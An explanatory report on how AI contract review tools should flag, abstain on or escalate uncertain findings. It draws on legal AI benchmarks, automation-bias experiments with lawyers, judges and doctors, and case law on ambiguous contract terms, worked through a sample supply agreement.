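# How AI contract review tools should signal uncertainty to lawyers

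## What an AI contract reviewer does and what the lawyer must still check

Contract review means reading an agreement to establish what each party has promised, what happens if one of them fails to keep its promises, and which terms a client should refuse or renegotiate. Lawyers do it before signature, when the other side sends a draft, and afterwards, when a company buys a business along with its contracts or when a dispute starts. The reviewer finds the important clauses, works out what they mean, compares them with the positions the client will accept, and proposes changes in a marked-up draft called a redline. Many firms and companies keep a list of acceptable and unacceptable terms, called a playbook. For instance, a playbook might allow a supplier to limit its liability to a year's fees, but not to any lower amount.

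AI contract review tools do some or all of these steps, and most now run on large language models, the software behind general chatbots. Their use is now common. *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a LexisNexis survey of 543 legal professionals in which 94% used AI for legal work, up from 61% a year earlier, and 53% used it for drafting and document review. LexisNexis sells such tools, and people who answer a survey about AI may be keener on it than their colleagues, but the rise in use is hard to doubt. General software companies have also entered the market. Microsoft launched a legal version of its Copilot assistant on 15 October 2026, with contract review among more than 20 legal functions (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant*).

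### From upload to findings

On a large job, the first task is to sort the contracts. In The Law Society's *How solicitors are using AI tools for contract review*, Iain Murdoch, head of legal AI at the firm Mills & Reeve, describes contracts that arrive in a zip file, sometimes as numbered scans without useful names. One tool extracts the date, the parties and any title from each scan and groups the documents, so that employment contracts go to one team and commercial agreements to another. The same tool or another then extracts key terms, or finds the contracts that come under a different jurisdiction or contain an uncommon clause. Murdoch says the tools let firms cover more contracts as well as work faster. To stay within a client's budget, a firm might once have read a tenth of the leases in a transaction, but it can now run all of them through the software.

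The sequence is shorter for a single negotiated agreement. The lawyer uploads the contract and, if the tool allows it, the playbook and a short description of the deal. The software converts the file to text, and the model checks the text against a list of questions or playbook positions. The tool then returns a list of findings, each of which is one answer about the contract, such as "the cap on liability equals twelve months' fees". A useful finding includes the exact words of the clause and their location so that the lawyer can find them in the contract.

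Some tools also edit the contract. For example, in the test environment that micro1 built with the law firm Crosby, the tool receives a Word file of the contract, a playbook for its own side, a brief on the deal, and an instruction naming the party it represents. It does not get the other side's playbook, just as in a real negotiation. It returns the same Word file with its changes marked. Its analysis leaves out anything missing from those inputs, unless the model guesses at it.

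### A supply agreement with four open points

A lawyer might upload a 40-page supply agreement together with the client's playbook, and find that only four points in the agreement cause trouble.

The first is the cap on liability, which equals "the fees paid in the twelve months before the claim". The agreement does not settle whether a claim arises when the event that caused the loss occurs or when the injured party later sends notice. The cap is £1.2 million if the date of the event counts, but £0.3 million if the date of the notice does, because fees had fallen by then.

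An exception to the cap refers to Section 9, but the parties renumbered the agreement during negotiation, and Section 9 now covers notices. Read literally, the exception applies to the notice rules, which nobody can have intended. The obligation the drafter had in mind is now in another section.

The third difficulty is that the agreement refers to Schedule 4, which the lawyer did not upload, and a tool cannot work out its contents from the other pages. Finally, the playbook contains no position on data loss. A tool can report the agreement's terms on this, but it has no standard for judging whether they are acceptable.

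These points call for different responses. A flag marks a finding to show the reviewer what is uncertain and what to check. Beside the liability cap, it would give both figures and direct the lawyer to check when a claim arises. An abstention means that the tool gives no finding because it lacks sufficient grounds. If the lawyer asks whether the terms in Schedule 4 meet the playbook, the tool should return no answer and give the missing file as the reason. Escalation means sending a question to someone in a specified role, with the material needed to decide it. The data-loss term could go to the partner responsible for the playbook, with the clause and a note that no position exists.

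Lawyers can also misjudge the tool's output. Over-reliance is accepting the output when it is wrong. For example, the tool reports a cap of £1.2 million where a court would fix it at £0.3 million, and the lawyer copies the larger figure into the advice. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right, as when the tool correctly marks the reference to Section 9 as broken and the lawyer, tired of trivial warnings, dismisses it. Automation bias is the broader tendency to favour automated output over other evidence. It leads people to follow wrong advice and also to miss problems the tool did not raise. A lawyer who notices a mention of Schedule 4 in the text, but doesn't pursue it because the tool reported no problems, shows automation bias without accepting any false statement.

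### How accurate the tools are

Published accuracy figures vary widely by task. On LegalBench, a collection of open-source legal reasoning tasks, the best model scored 88.56% on 1 October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. Scores are lower on tasks closer to contract review.

RedlineBench, which Crosby and micro1 released in June 2026, comes closest to the whole job. It consists of three simulated negotiations over business software, each with four alternating turns. Practising lawyers wrote their own redlines and turned the decisions they thought most important into pass-or-fail criteria. The models then worked from the same documents, and a panel of three language models graded the results by majority vote. micro1 reported these scores, in per cent:

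| Model | Overall | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3 | 22.6 | 54.8 | 53.7 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1 | 21.9 | 50.7 | 55.7 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4 | 17.9 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 58.8 |

The first turn matters most here because the model receives a clean document and must find the problems itself, which is also the position of a lawyer who has just uploaded a supply agreement. Every model did worst on that turn. A model can lose marks for an edit that merely differs from the lawyer's, and the designers tried to limit this by having several lawyers start each negotiation independently. Differences in taste do not seem to explain the result, however, because the models' scores fell towards 30 to 40% on the issues where the lawyers agreed most strongly.

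The models also passed 80 to 99% of the criteria when the right response was to accept the other side's edit, but only 6 to 50% when the right response was to push back. So if a tool lets the other side's edit through without comment, that is only weak evidence that the edit is harmless.

Crosby, the company behind RedlineBench, has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI-assisted contract work at fixed fees, and Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) reported that it will fund two research fellows with OpenAI, whose model ranked first. Claude Fable 5 was run only once, while the other models were run three times. The October LegalBench ranking already includes successors such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so current tools may well do better than the June figures.

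An earlier study compared lawyers with commercial products rather than bare models. In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave the same questions to four legal AI tools and to independent lawyers, who did not know they were taking part in a study. On extracting information from documents, the best tool scored 75.1% and the lawyers 71.1%, but the margins of error overlap. On redlining, the lawyers scored 79.7%, and the two tools that took part scored 65.0% and 53.6%. Vendors could withdraw a product from any task before publication, and some did, so the published scores may overstate how well these tools perform.

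The average scores in that study do not show when a tool missed part of an answer. The tools could easily copy out a clause headed "Assignment", but when asked for any text that disclaimed warranties, none found all three of the relevant clauses. Each found at least one, which would have looked like a complete answer to anyone who did not already know the contract. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes Vals AI's follow-up, which tested legal research and so does not show whether the products have since fixed this problem.

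More recent testing also found that AI models miss errors in contracts. *ContractScrub*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured what share of errors each model found in contracts that experienced lawyers had prepared with wrong references, misused defined terms and inconsistent language. Only one model found more than 60% of the errors on average across the categories. The broken reference to Section 9 is one such error. These errors are not rare. *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) reports research by Spellbook, a company that sells contract software and gains from the finding.

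*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) used twelve model contracts from Japanese government bodies and took its checklists of points a reviewer should raise from their official commentary. Claude Opus covered about 48% of the points. The researchers also trained a smaller model to spot one-sided terms, such as uncapped liability for one party, that they had planted in sound clauses. This skill did not carry over to the official checklists, which emphasise consequences for a start-up, including a later sale or stock-market listing. Recognising a harsh clause appears to be a different ability from seeing how it would affect a particular client.

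Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, has published higher figures. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, ran ten large models through the company's tests and recorded scores between 68.3% and 77.2% on contract understanding. Averaging these scores with the others would be a mistake because each test measures something different. All the results suggest that a buyer cannot infer a tool's performance on contracts from its performance on general legal questions. Models score lowest on tasks where they aren't told where to look.

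### How much checking the law asks for

Professional rules leave the responsibility with the lawyer. The main American guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in 2024. As Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, explains, it advises lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations and to verify what it produces. The amount of verification depends on the tool and on the specific task, and a lawyer may do less where earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". (Williams adds that the evidence for such a judgment barely exists for legal tools.)

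New York's Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, contains a model rule that judges may adopt for papers submitted to the state's courts. Where a judge adopts it, anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing must carefully review it and make sure that it contains no invented cases or statutes. The rule does not cover a supply agreement that two companies negotiate between themselves, although a New York lawyer working on that agreement still owes the client the ordinary duty of competence.

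Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it falls within a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Ordinary review of private commercial contracts meets neither condition, so Article 14 does not normally apply to it. A design that encourages over-reliance does not make a tool high-risk either, because the Act does not include it among the criteria.

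That leaves the proportionate standard of Opinion 512, under which the lawyer checks some findings on the supply agreement more thoroughly than others. If the tool reports which country's law governs the contract and quotes the clause, the lawyer can confirm the finding in a few seconds. The liability cap takes longer, because the tool can quote the clause perfectly and still get the figure wrong by £0.9 million. The lawyer has to follow the reference to Section 9, obtain Schedule 4, and get a decision from the client on data loss. Omissions take the most work to check. Williams observes that nothing in an AI-drafted legal document points to what is missing, and that the only way to find it is to do the work again. With a contract, a lawyer who doubts the list of findings can at least read all 40 pages, but that is the work the tool was supposed to save.

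## How much reviewers over-trust automated advice

In an experiment on non-disclosure agreements, participants missed most of the model's errors and also got many statements wrong that the model had answered correctly. This gives some reason to doubt the assumption behind professional rules that a lawyer who checks a tool's findings will notice the wrong ones. A later trial with court files had a much better result.

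### Checking statements against non-disclosure agreements

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, recruited people online who worked in legal functions. Each participant saw up to six non-disclosure agreements, each with a statement about its contents, for instance that the recipient may share confidential information with its employees. The participant decided whether the agreement supported the statement, contradicted it or did not address it. This task is close to checking a contract against one position in a playbook.

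A language model had already answered the same question. The researchers hid its answer at first so that participants would not copy it without reading the agreement. After a delay of between half a minute and just over a minute, participants could choose to reveal the answer and its confidence score, the model's probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is correct. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on each statement and finish within seven minutes.

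The researchers ran five versions of the task, with 35 to 40 people in each, and collected 1,108 answers. Some versions added an "I don't know" option, feedback after each answer, or material meant to explain the model's choice. Depending on the version, participants were right in 76% to 87% of cases when the model was right, but in only 14% to 28% when it was wrong. Choosing at random among the three options would have given the right answer a third of the time. When a participant and the model were both wrong, they gave the same answer in at least 80% of cases. Participants reported moderate to high confidence even in their wrong answers, and they chose "I don't know" for at most about 3% of statements.

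In every version of the experiment, participants with access to the model's answers scored at least 9.5 F1 points below the model working alone. F1 combines precision and recall. If the contracts contradict fourteen statements, and a reviewer marks ten statements as contradicted and is right about seven, precision is 70% (seven of ten) and recall is 50% (seven of fourteen). F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or about 58% in this example. A reviewer therefore can't score well by marking everything, or by marking only the obvious cases.

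On the full set of test statements, the model was right about 89% of the time. Participants in the plainest version were right in 76% of cases where the model was right and 28% of cases where it was wrong. By a rough calculation, a reviewer who performed like them on 100 such statements would correctly answer 68 of the 89 that the model got right and 3 of the 11 that it got wrong, for a total of 71. Both would be wrong on eight statements, and these are the cases a supervising lawyer worries about. But the reviewer would also get 21 statements wrong that the model had answered correctly, which reduces accuracy far more.

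These figures measure more than trust, because many of the mistakes were the participants' own. In the versions where the researchers counted, participants revealed the model's answer for only a little over half of the statements. No group worked without the model under the same time limit. In a pilot, five people judged two statements unaided. All five were right about the short agreement and four about the long one. This suggests that such people can do the task, but the pilot is far too small to serve as a baseline.

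Some of the model's apparent errors may not have been errors. In a follow-up experiment on handing difficult cases to people, one of the researchers rechecked 29 answers on statements the model had apparently got wrong, and in 11 of them agreed with the participant rather than the official label. The 28% figure therefore probably understates how well people do when the model is actually wrong.

The researchers also used an old, small model, Flan-T5-3B from 2022, which they had trained further on this kind of question. It gave a label and a score but didn't quote a clause or state a reason. Contract tools now run on much stronger models and can do both, so 28% is not a reliable estimate of how often a lawyer would catch a current tool's errors.

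### Reviewing court files with cited recommendations

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool that quotes its evidence. A court grants a default judgment to the claimant when the defendant never responds. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests for them a year in debt-collection cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts, and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment altogether, such as a claim filed too late.

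The tool checks a case file of about 55 pages against seven legal requirements. For each one, a language model first extracts the relevant quotations and tables. The software looks for those passages in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes its recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the passages. This check removes invented quotations, but those that remain can still be irrelevant or misread.

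The researchers trained 66 law students in person for 80 minutes and then asked each to review twelve cases, with at most ten minutes per case. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool. Students with the tool judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. They also scored one to three points higher than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, but this difference was not statistically significant.

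Reviewers could miss defects and still score high on accuracy because most files met most requirements. For example, claimants had to prove who had owned the debt since the original lender gave it up, and only 6 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect on this point. A student who approved every file would have scored 97% on this requirement, compared with 93% for students with the tool. The number of defects caught is a better measure of how well students checked the files. The researchers' figures imply that unaided students caught 67 of 89 defects and students with the tool caught 75. Six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement, which was to compare the amount requested with the amount in the original complaint. Most of the remaining improvement came from fewer false alarms.

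Students using the tool caught most of its mistakes. On several requirements, however, unaided students did slightly better on the files where the tool was wrong, so some students with the tool had probably followed bad advice on questions they could have answered correctly alone. There were few such cases, and the gains from correct advice outweighed them.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in almost every respect that could affect how people use advice.

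| | Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues | Worledge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | People in legal functions, recruited online | Law students |
| Preparation | Task instructions, with feedback after each answer in some versions | 80 minutes of training with practice cases |
| Time limit | 7 minutes per statement | 10 minutes per case, covering seven requirements |
| Advice | Label and confidence score, with highlights or training examples in some versions | Recommendation, explanation and linked quotations |
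| Decision | Supported, contradicted or not mentioned | Satisfied or not satisfied |
| Model | Flan-T5-3B | GPT-4.1 |

The two studies' main results also come from different comparisons. Worledge and colleagues compared people who had the tool with people who did not, while Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues mainly compared people who had the model's answers with the model itself. Both teams made the second comparison, and their results did differ on it. The law students roughly matched their tool, while the reviewers of the non-disclosure agreements performed well below theirs.

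Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. The reviewers of the non-disclosure agreements averaged about 212 seconds per statement, while the law students needed about 49 seconds per requirement without the tool and 37 with it. The models' accuracy did not differ widely either. Flan-T5-3B was right on about 89% of its test statements, and the court tool was right on 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement. The newer model's explanations and references to specific passages may have mattered more than its accuracy.

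Training is a plausible cause. In the experiment on non-disclosure agreements, the share of correct answers rose with feedback after each answer, from 77% to 84% where the model was right and from 14% to 27% where it was wrong. Only the first gain was reported as statistically significant. In other trials, training changed how people used these systems. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, found that about ten minutes of training raised law students' use of AI in an exam from 26% to 41%.

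*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. Judges trained specifically on their AI assistant used it about four times as much as judges given the same assistant and a general course on technology and law. The specific training also shifted their use away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are hard to verify, and towards tasks such as improving a text. The experiment measured cases resolved, appeals and writing quality, so its results cannot show whether trained judges catch more wrong answers.

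The citations could also explain much of the difference, because a student could open the cited page and compare it with the recommendation. Accuracy rose most for facts buried in the file, such as the date of the last payment, the debtor's address and the outstanding balance. Confirming a date on a given page takes less time than finding it in 55 pages. However, no group used the court tool without citations, so it is unknown how much the citations helped.

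The task itself is another possible cause. A reviewer cannot confirm that a contract omits something by reading one quoted passage. In the supply agreement, a reviewer can check the governing law by reading one clause, but no single passage shows how to correct the broken reference to Section 9.

Neither team tested the effect of training, citations, time limit or model on its own, so a buyer can't conclude from these experiments that adding citations to a contract tool, or holding an 80-minute course, would by itself produce the better result.

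### No trial with practising lawyers and planted errors

In the most useful experiment, researchers would plant errors in a list of findings about a contract, give the list and the contract to practising lawyers, and count how many errors the lawyers caught. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

Several studies come close to measuring how much reviewers over-trust automated advice, but do not measure it directly. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which four lawyers specialising in software and intellectual property used a model to review dataset licences. The lawyers saved a great deal of time, but the researchers did not measure whether their accuracy changed. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) covers a comparison of 13 AI tools with lawyers on 30 drafting tasks. The lawyers produced a reliable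 first draft 56.7% of the time and the best tool 73.3%, but the lawyers did not check the tools' work. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which about 100 law students used AI at several stages of writing a memo. Using it for revision sometimes made strong drafts worse.

The shortage of evidence that Williams describes therefore extends to how easily a reader can detect a legal tool's errors. Medical researchers have gone further, and several have deliberately shown doctors wrong advice.

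### Doctors who received wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40, the researchers made 12 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

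| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. A supervising lawyer therefore has reason to be cautious about relying on seniority alone. The experiment used a simulated product that made unusually many errors after the opening run, so the percentages do not predict what happens in a hospital, let alone a law firm.

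General education about AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of doctors who had completed a course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, the course lasted 20 hours, and the 44 doctors then worked through six fictional cases in which they could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did. Doctors whose suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had none.

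An AI tool can mislead a reviewer as much by missing a problem as by making a false statement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI failed to mark cancers visible on the scan. The median share of cancers readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A lawyer may likewise pass quickly over a clause that the tool doesn't flag, although nobody seems to have tested this with eye-tracking.

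The evidence on citations is mixed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then decide whether to change their answers after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 correct ones.

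The researchers also asked the physicians whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The experiment does not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, because the numbers are small and the physicians judged the sources themselves. The AI's most persuasive errors may simply have come with convincing sources.

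The result still points to a risk in reviewing the supply agreement's liability cap. An accurate quotation can appear to support the wrong figure, and a lawyer who checks only that the quotation is genuine will approve that figure.

Other medical studies reported smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate isn't comparable with the mammogram results, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI gave good advice. The experts also corrected 29 errors by following the AI, so changing their minds introduced slightly more errors than it fixed.

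*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not reliably tell notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but this kind of test can't show how the doctors would have reacted to a wrong assessment.

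*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews randomised trials from 2024 to 2026 in which doctors working with a model, like the reviewers of the non-disclosure agreements, did not automatically do better than the model alone. Giving a professional the final decision does not guarantee that the result will combine the strengths of the professional and the model.

### How complacency develops

Reviewers who start out careful can come to check a system less if it usually works, a pattern called automation complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions involve a person who monitors an automated system, checks it too rarely, and performs worse as a result. Researchers have observed complacency in both experts and novices.

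High reliability encourages lawyers to over-trust a tool. Suppose a tool is right on 98% of its findings and returns 30 findings on each contract. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 findings are correct is 0.98^30, or about 55%. A lawyer who checks every finding will therefore find no errors on more than half of all contracts. After a few of these, checking starts to look like a waste of time, even though the tool will make about six errors over ten contracts.

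Rare errors are also hard to notice, even for someone who is still trying to catch them. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* summarises research showing that people become worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. Operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure.

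Contract tools are far less reliable than that, but a lawyer may find this hard to learn from experience. A pilot usually finds out quickly when an autopilot has failed, but a lawyer may not discover that a tool gave the wrong figure for a liability cap until a dispute years later, if ever. Until then, the lawyer will count the tool's answer as another success.

A less reliable tool would not prevent over-trust. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the system failed more often, but still detected fewer errors than people who did the task by hand.

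Workload may make over-trust worse. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators might stop tracking how well a system performs and rely on the opinion they formed earlier, but the experiment did not test this because its participants had only one task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often the experts gave up a correct judgment, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

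*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. A busy lawyer reviewing the supply agreement would then be most likely to accept the findings that most need checking, such as the liability cap, and to spend their time confirming easier ones, such as the governing law.

### Judges who depart from the advice

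The main evidence against a general tendency to over-trust automated advice comes from studies of judges. In parts of the United States, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score calculated from factors such as age and criminal history. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research on these scores and found no sign of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. Several other studies found that judges often overrode the scores, and in one of them the influence of the recommendations faded over time.

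A judge who follows advice 70% of the time would have reached many of the same conclusions anyway, so that rate does not measure how often the advice changed a decision. Departing from advice is not always good judgment either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although that is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave before trial.

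Judges also have reasons to disregard a risk score that a lawyer may not have with a contract tool. The scores are only moderately accurate: when one defendant goes on to miss court or reoffend and another does not, pretrial instruments rank the two correctly about 64% to 73% of the time. A judge can also see the defendant and read details the instrument never received, and must weigh the harm of jailing someone needlessly against that of releasing someone dangerous. A contract finding usually concerns words that both the tool and the lawyer can read, and it often comes with a quotation. The lawyer is therefore in much the same position as the physicians who saw an AI's answer beside its sources.

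## Sort the kinds of uncertainty in a contract

A lawyer who sees "low confidence" beside the liability cap cannot tell what to do next. The clause may be unclear, the tool may have misread a clear clause, or the answer may depend on a schedule that nobody uploaded. The lawyer can catch a misreading by rereading the clause, but has to obtain a missing schedule. A useful flag therefore identifies the kind of uncertainty, and there are at least six.

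| Situation | Test | Who can resolve it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words have two reasonable readings | Each reading fits the words, and they lead to different results | The lawyer, with whoever negotiated the clause; a court if the parties fall out | Flag both readings and the result of each |
| Two clauses conflict | A party can't comply with both, and no other term gives one of them priority | The lawyer, then both parties by amendment | Flag and quote both clauses |
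| The contract is silent | All the documents are present, and none has a term on the point | The lawyer, on what the law supplies; the client, on whether to ask for a term | Report that no term was found, and flag it if the client needs one |
| A document or fact is missing | The answer depends on something the tool does not have | Whoever holds the document or knows the fact | Abstain and ask for it |
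| The answer depends on governing law or the client's preference | Lawyers agree about the words but would answer differently for another country or client | A lawyer qualified in that law, or the person responsible for the playbook | Escalate with the clause and the question |
| The text is clear, but the model may have misread it | Careful readers agree on the answer, but the finding doesn't match the quoted words or changes on a second run | The reviewing lawyer, by reading the clause | Run the check again, and flag the exact words if doubt remains |

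A tool should look for missing documents first, because they may answer the other questions. For example, Schedule 4 of the supply agreement might define "claim" and so settle when a claim arises.

### The four open points in the supply agreement

The liability cap has two reasonable readings because, in ordinary legal English, a "claim" can be either the right to compensation, which exists once the event has caused a loss, or the demand that the injured party later sends. The two readings lead to the two figures of £1.2 million and £0.3 million. Courts in the country whose law governs the contract may already have interpreted similar wording, so the lawyer may need to ask a specialist.

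The broken reference to Section 9 is closest to a conflict between clauses, because the number and the words around it point to different sections. It doesn't have two reasonable readings, since the literal one makes no sense. An English court can correct an obvious drafting mistake if it is also clear what the parties meant. But a lawyer can avoid going to court by finding the old Section 9 in an earlier draft and asking the other side to correct the number.

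Schedule 4 is a missing document. The data-loss term depends on the client's preference, but it is easy to misclassify because the contract covers data loss and the playbook doesn't. If the tool reported that the contract had no data-loss term, the lawyer would start drafting a clause that already exists.

The tool could misread any of these four points, though none is itself a misreading. Suppose it reported that the cap equals the fees *payable* in the previous twelve months, when the clause refers to fees *paid*. The difference could be large if the customer pays late. The lawyer can settle the matter by reading one line, without consulting the client or finding out who negotiated the clause.

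### How courts treat ambiguous words

Lawyers call a term ambiguous when it can reasonably bear more than one meaning. The classic English case is *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), in which a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer meant the first, and the seller sent the cotton on the second. The court found for the buyer without giving reasons. Lawyers have since taken the case to mean that there is no contract if the parties attach different meanings to an essential term and neither meaning is better.

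No contract review tool would have flagged the word *Peerless*, because the document looked clear and the ambiguity came from a fact about shipping. The American case *Frigaliment* (1960) involved a word that a tool could have caught. A Swiss company ordered frozen "chicken" from a New York seller and received older birds suitable only for stewing. The buyer argued that "chicken" meant young birds for broiling or frying. Judge Henry Friendly found the word ambiguous and considered the rest of the contract, the parties' messages, testimony from the trade, government regulations and market prices. The buyer lost because it had not proved that the parties used the narrower meaning.

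Courts disagree about when to look at such evidence. Under the textual approach, a judge looks only at the document if its words are clear. After Hurricane Katrina, insurers and policyholders fought over whether "flood" in an insurance policy included water from levees that had failed because of human negligence. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia, two treatises and earlier cases, and held that the word unambiguously covered any inundation, whatever its cause.

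Under the contextual approach, a judge may consider the negotiations and the customs of the trade before deciding whether the words are clear. California courts ask whether the language is "reasonably susceptible" to the meaning a party proposes. In *Trident* (1988), borrowers with a $56 million loan wanted to repay early after interest rates fell, although the loan note said they "shall not have the right" to do so. They relied on another clause that set a 10% charge if the lender called in the loan after a default. Judge Alex Kozinski thought the wording plainly ruled out early repayment, but he sent the case back because he believed California law required the court to hear the borrowers' evidence.

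English courts consider background facts that both parties could have known, but they generally refuse to use the negotiations as evidence of what the words mean. An email in which the parties discussed the word "claim" could therefore decide how the supply agreement's cap applies in California but be inadmissible in London. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) notes that even within one legal system, judges have no agreed threshold for how unclear a text must be before it counts as ambiguous. Since a tool has no correct threshold to look up, it does better to set out the competing readings than to declare a clause ambiguous or unambiguous.

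### When the negotiators left a point open on purpose

In *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman sorts contractual silence into three kinds. Sometimes nobody thought of the problem. Sometimes the parties agreed on the answer and didn't bother to write it down. Sometimes they disagreed and left the point open because settling it might have lost them the deal. Hoffman adds that courts mostly treat all three alike because they look alike from the outside.

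Negotiators can use vague wording to leave a disagreement unresolved. In the supply agreement, one side may have wanted the cap to depend on the date of the event and the other on the date of the notice. Both could sign a clause that said "before the claim", each hoping to win the argument if it came up.

If the tool then reports only £1.2 million, it adopts a reading that one party may have refused to accept. Hoffman describes enforcing a model's answer in that situation as "awarding the pot to whoever liked the machine's guess". The client also loses a choice, because the lawyer may not know that the words can be read another way. The lawyer might sensibly advise leaving the words alone, because asking to clarify them would reopen an argument that the client could lose, or might just as sensibly decide that £0.9 million is too much to leave to a court.

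A tool that edits the document can do more damage. If it changes "the claim" to "the event giving rise to the claim" to tidy the wording, the other side will see the change in the next draft and learn that the point worries the client. The tool should therefore report both readings in a note visible only to the client's side, and suggest asking whoever negotiated the clause whether the wording was intentional.

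### The case for models as interpreters

Arbel and Hoffman (2023), in *Generative Interpretation*, proposed that courts use language models to estimate what the parties meant. Their main reasons are that interpretation is expensive and that critics still suspect judges of choosing dictionaries and grammar rules that lead to the result they prefer. A model costs little to use, has processed far more ordinary writing than any dictionary editor, and can take a whole contract into account. Both sides can also run the same query.

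One of their examples is a Florida divorce. A prenuptial agreement tied the husband's payment to the number of full years the couple had been married when "a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". The wife filed after seven years, withdrew the petition and filed again after ten. She would receive $2.7 million if the first petition counted and $4.2 million if the second did. The court ruled that the first counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to a model and asked which filing determined the length of the marriage. The model assigned a probability of 94.72% to "second" as the next word of its answer and 0.68% to "first".

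They warn against taking these percentages literally. Each spouse thought the wording was clearly in their own favour. The example is a good argument for showing both readings in contract review, because a tool that reported only the second date, with 95% confidence, would have hidden a $1.5 million dispute.

Critics replied that the answers depend too much on how the question is worded. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) used an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". A small open model answered that it could. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model answered that it typically did not. This was a demonstration of the risk, with only one answer to each wording. Jonathan Choi tested the problem on a larger scale in a 2025 manuscript. According to Scher, he put more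 than 2,000 variations of one legal question to GPT-4o, which sometimes assigned complete confidence to one answer and sometimes to its opposite. Agreement among eight models was close to zero (0.051), compared with 0.285 among 1,007 people.

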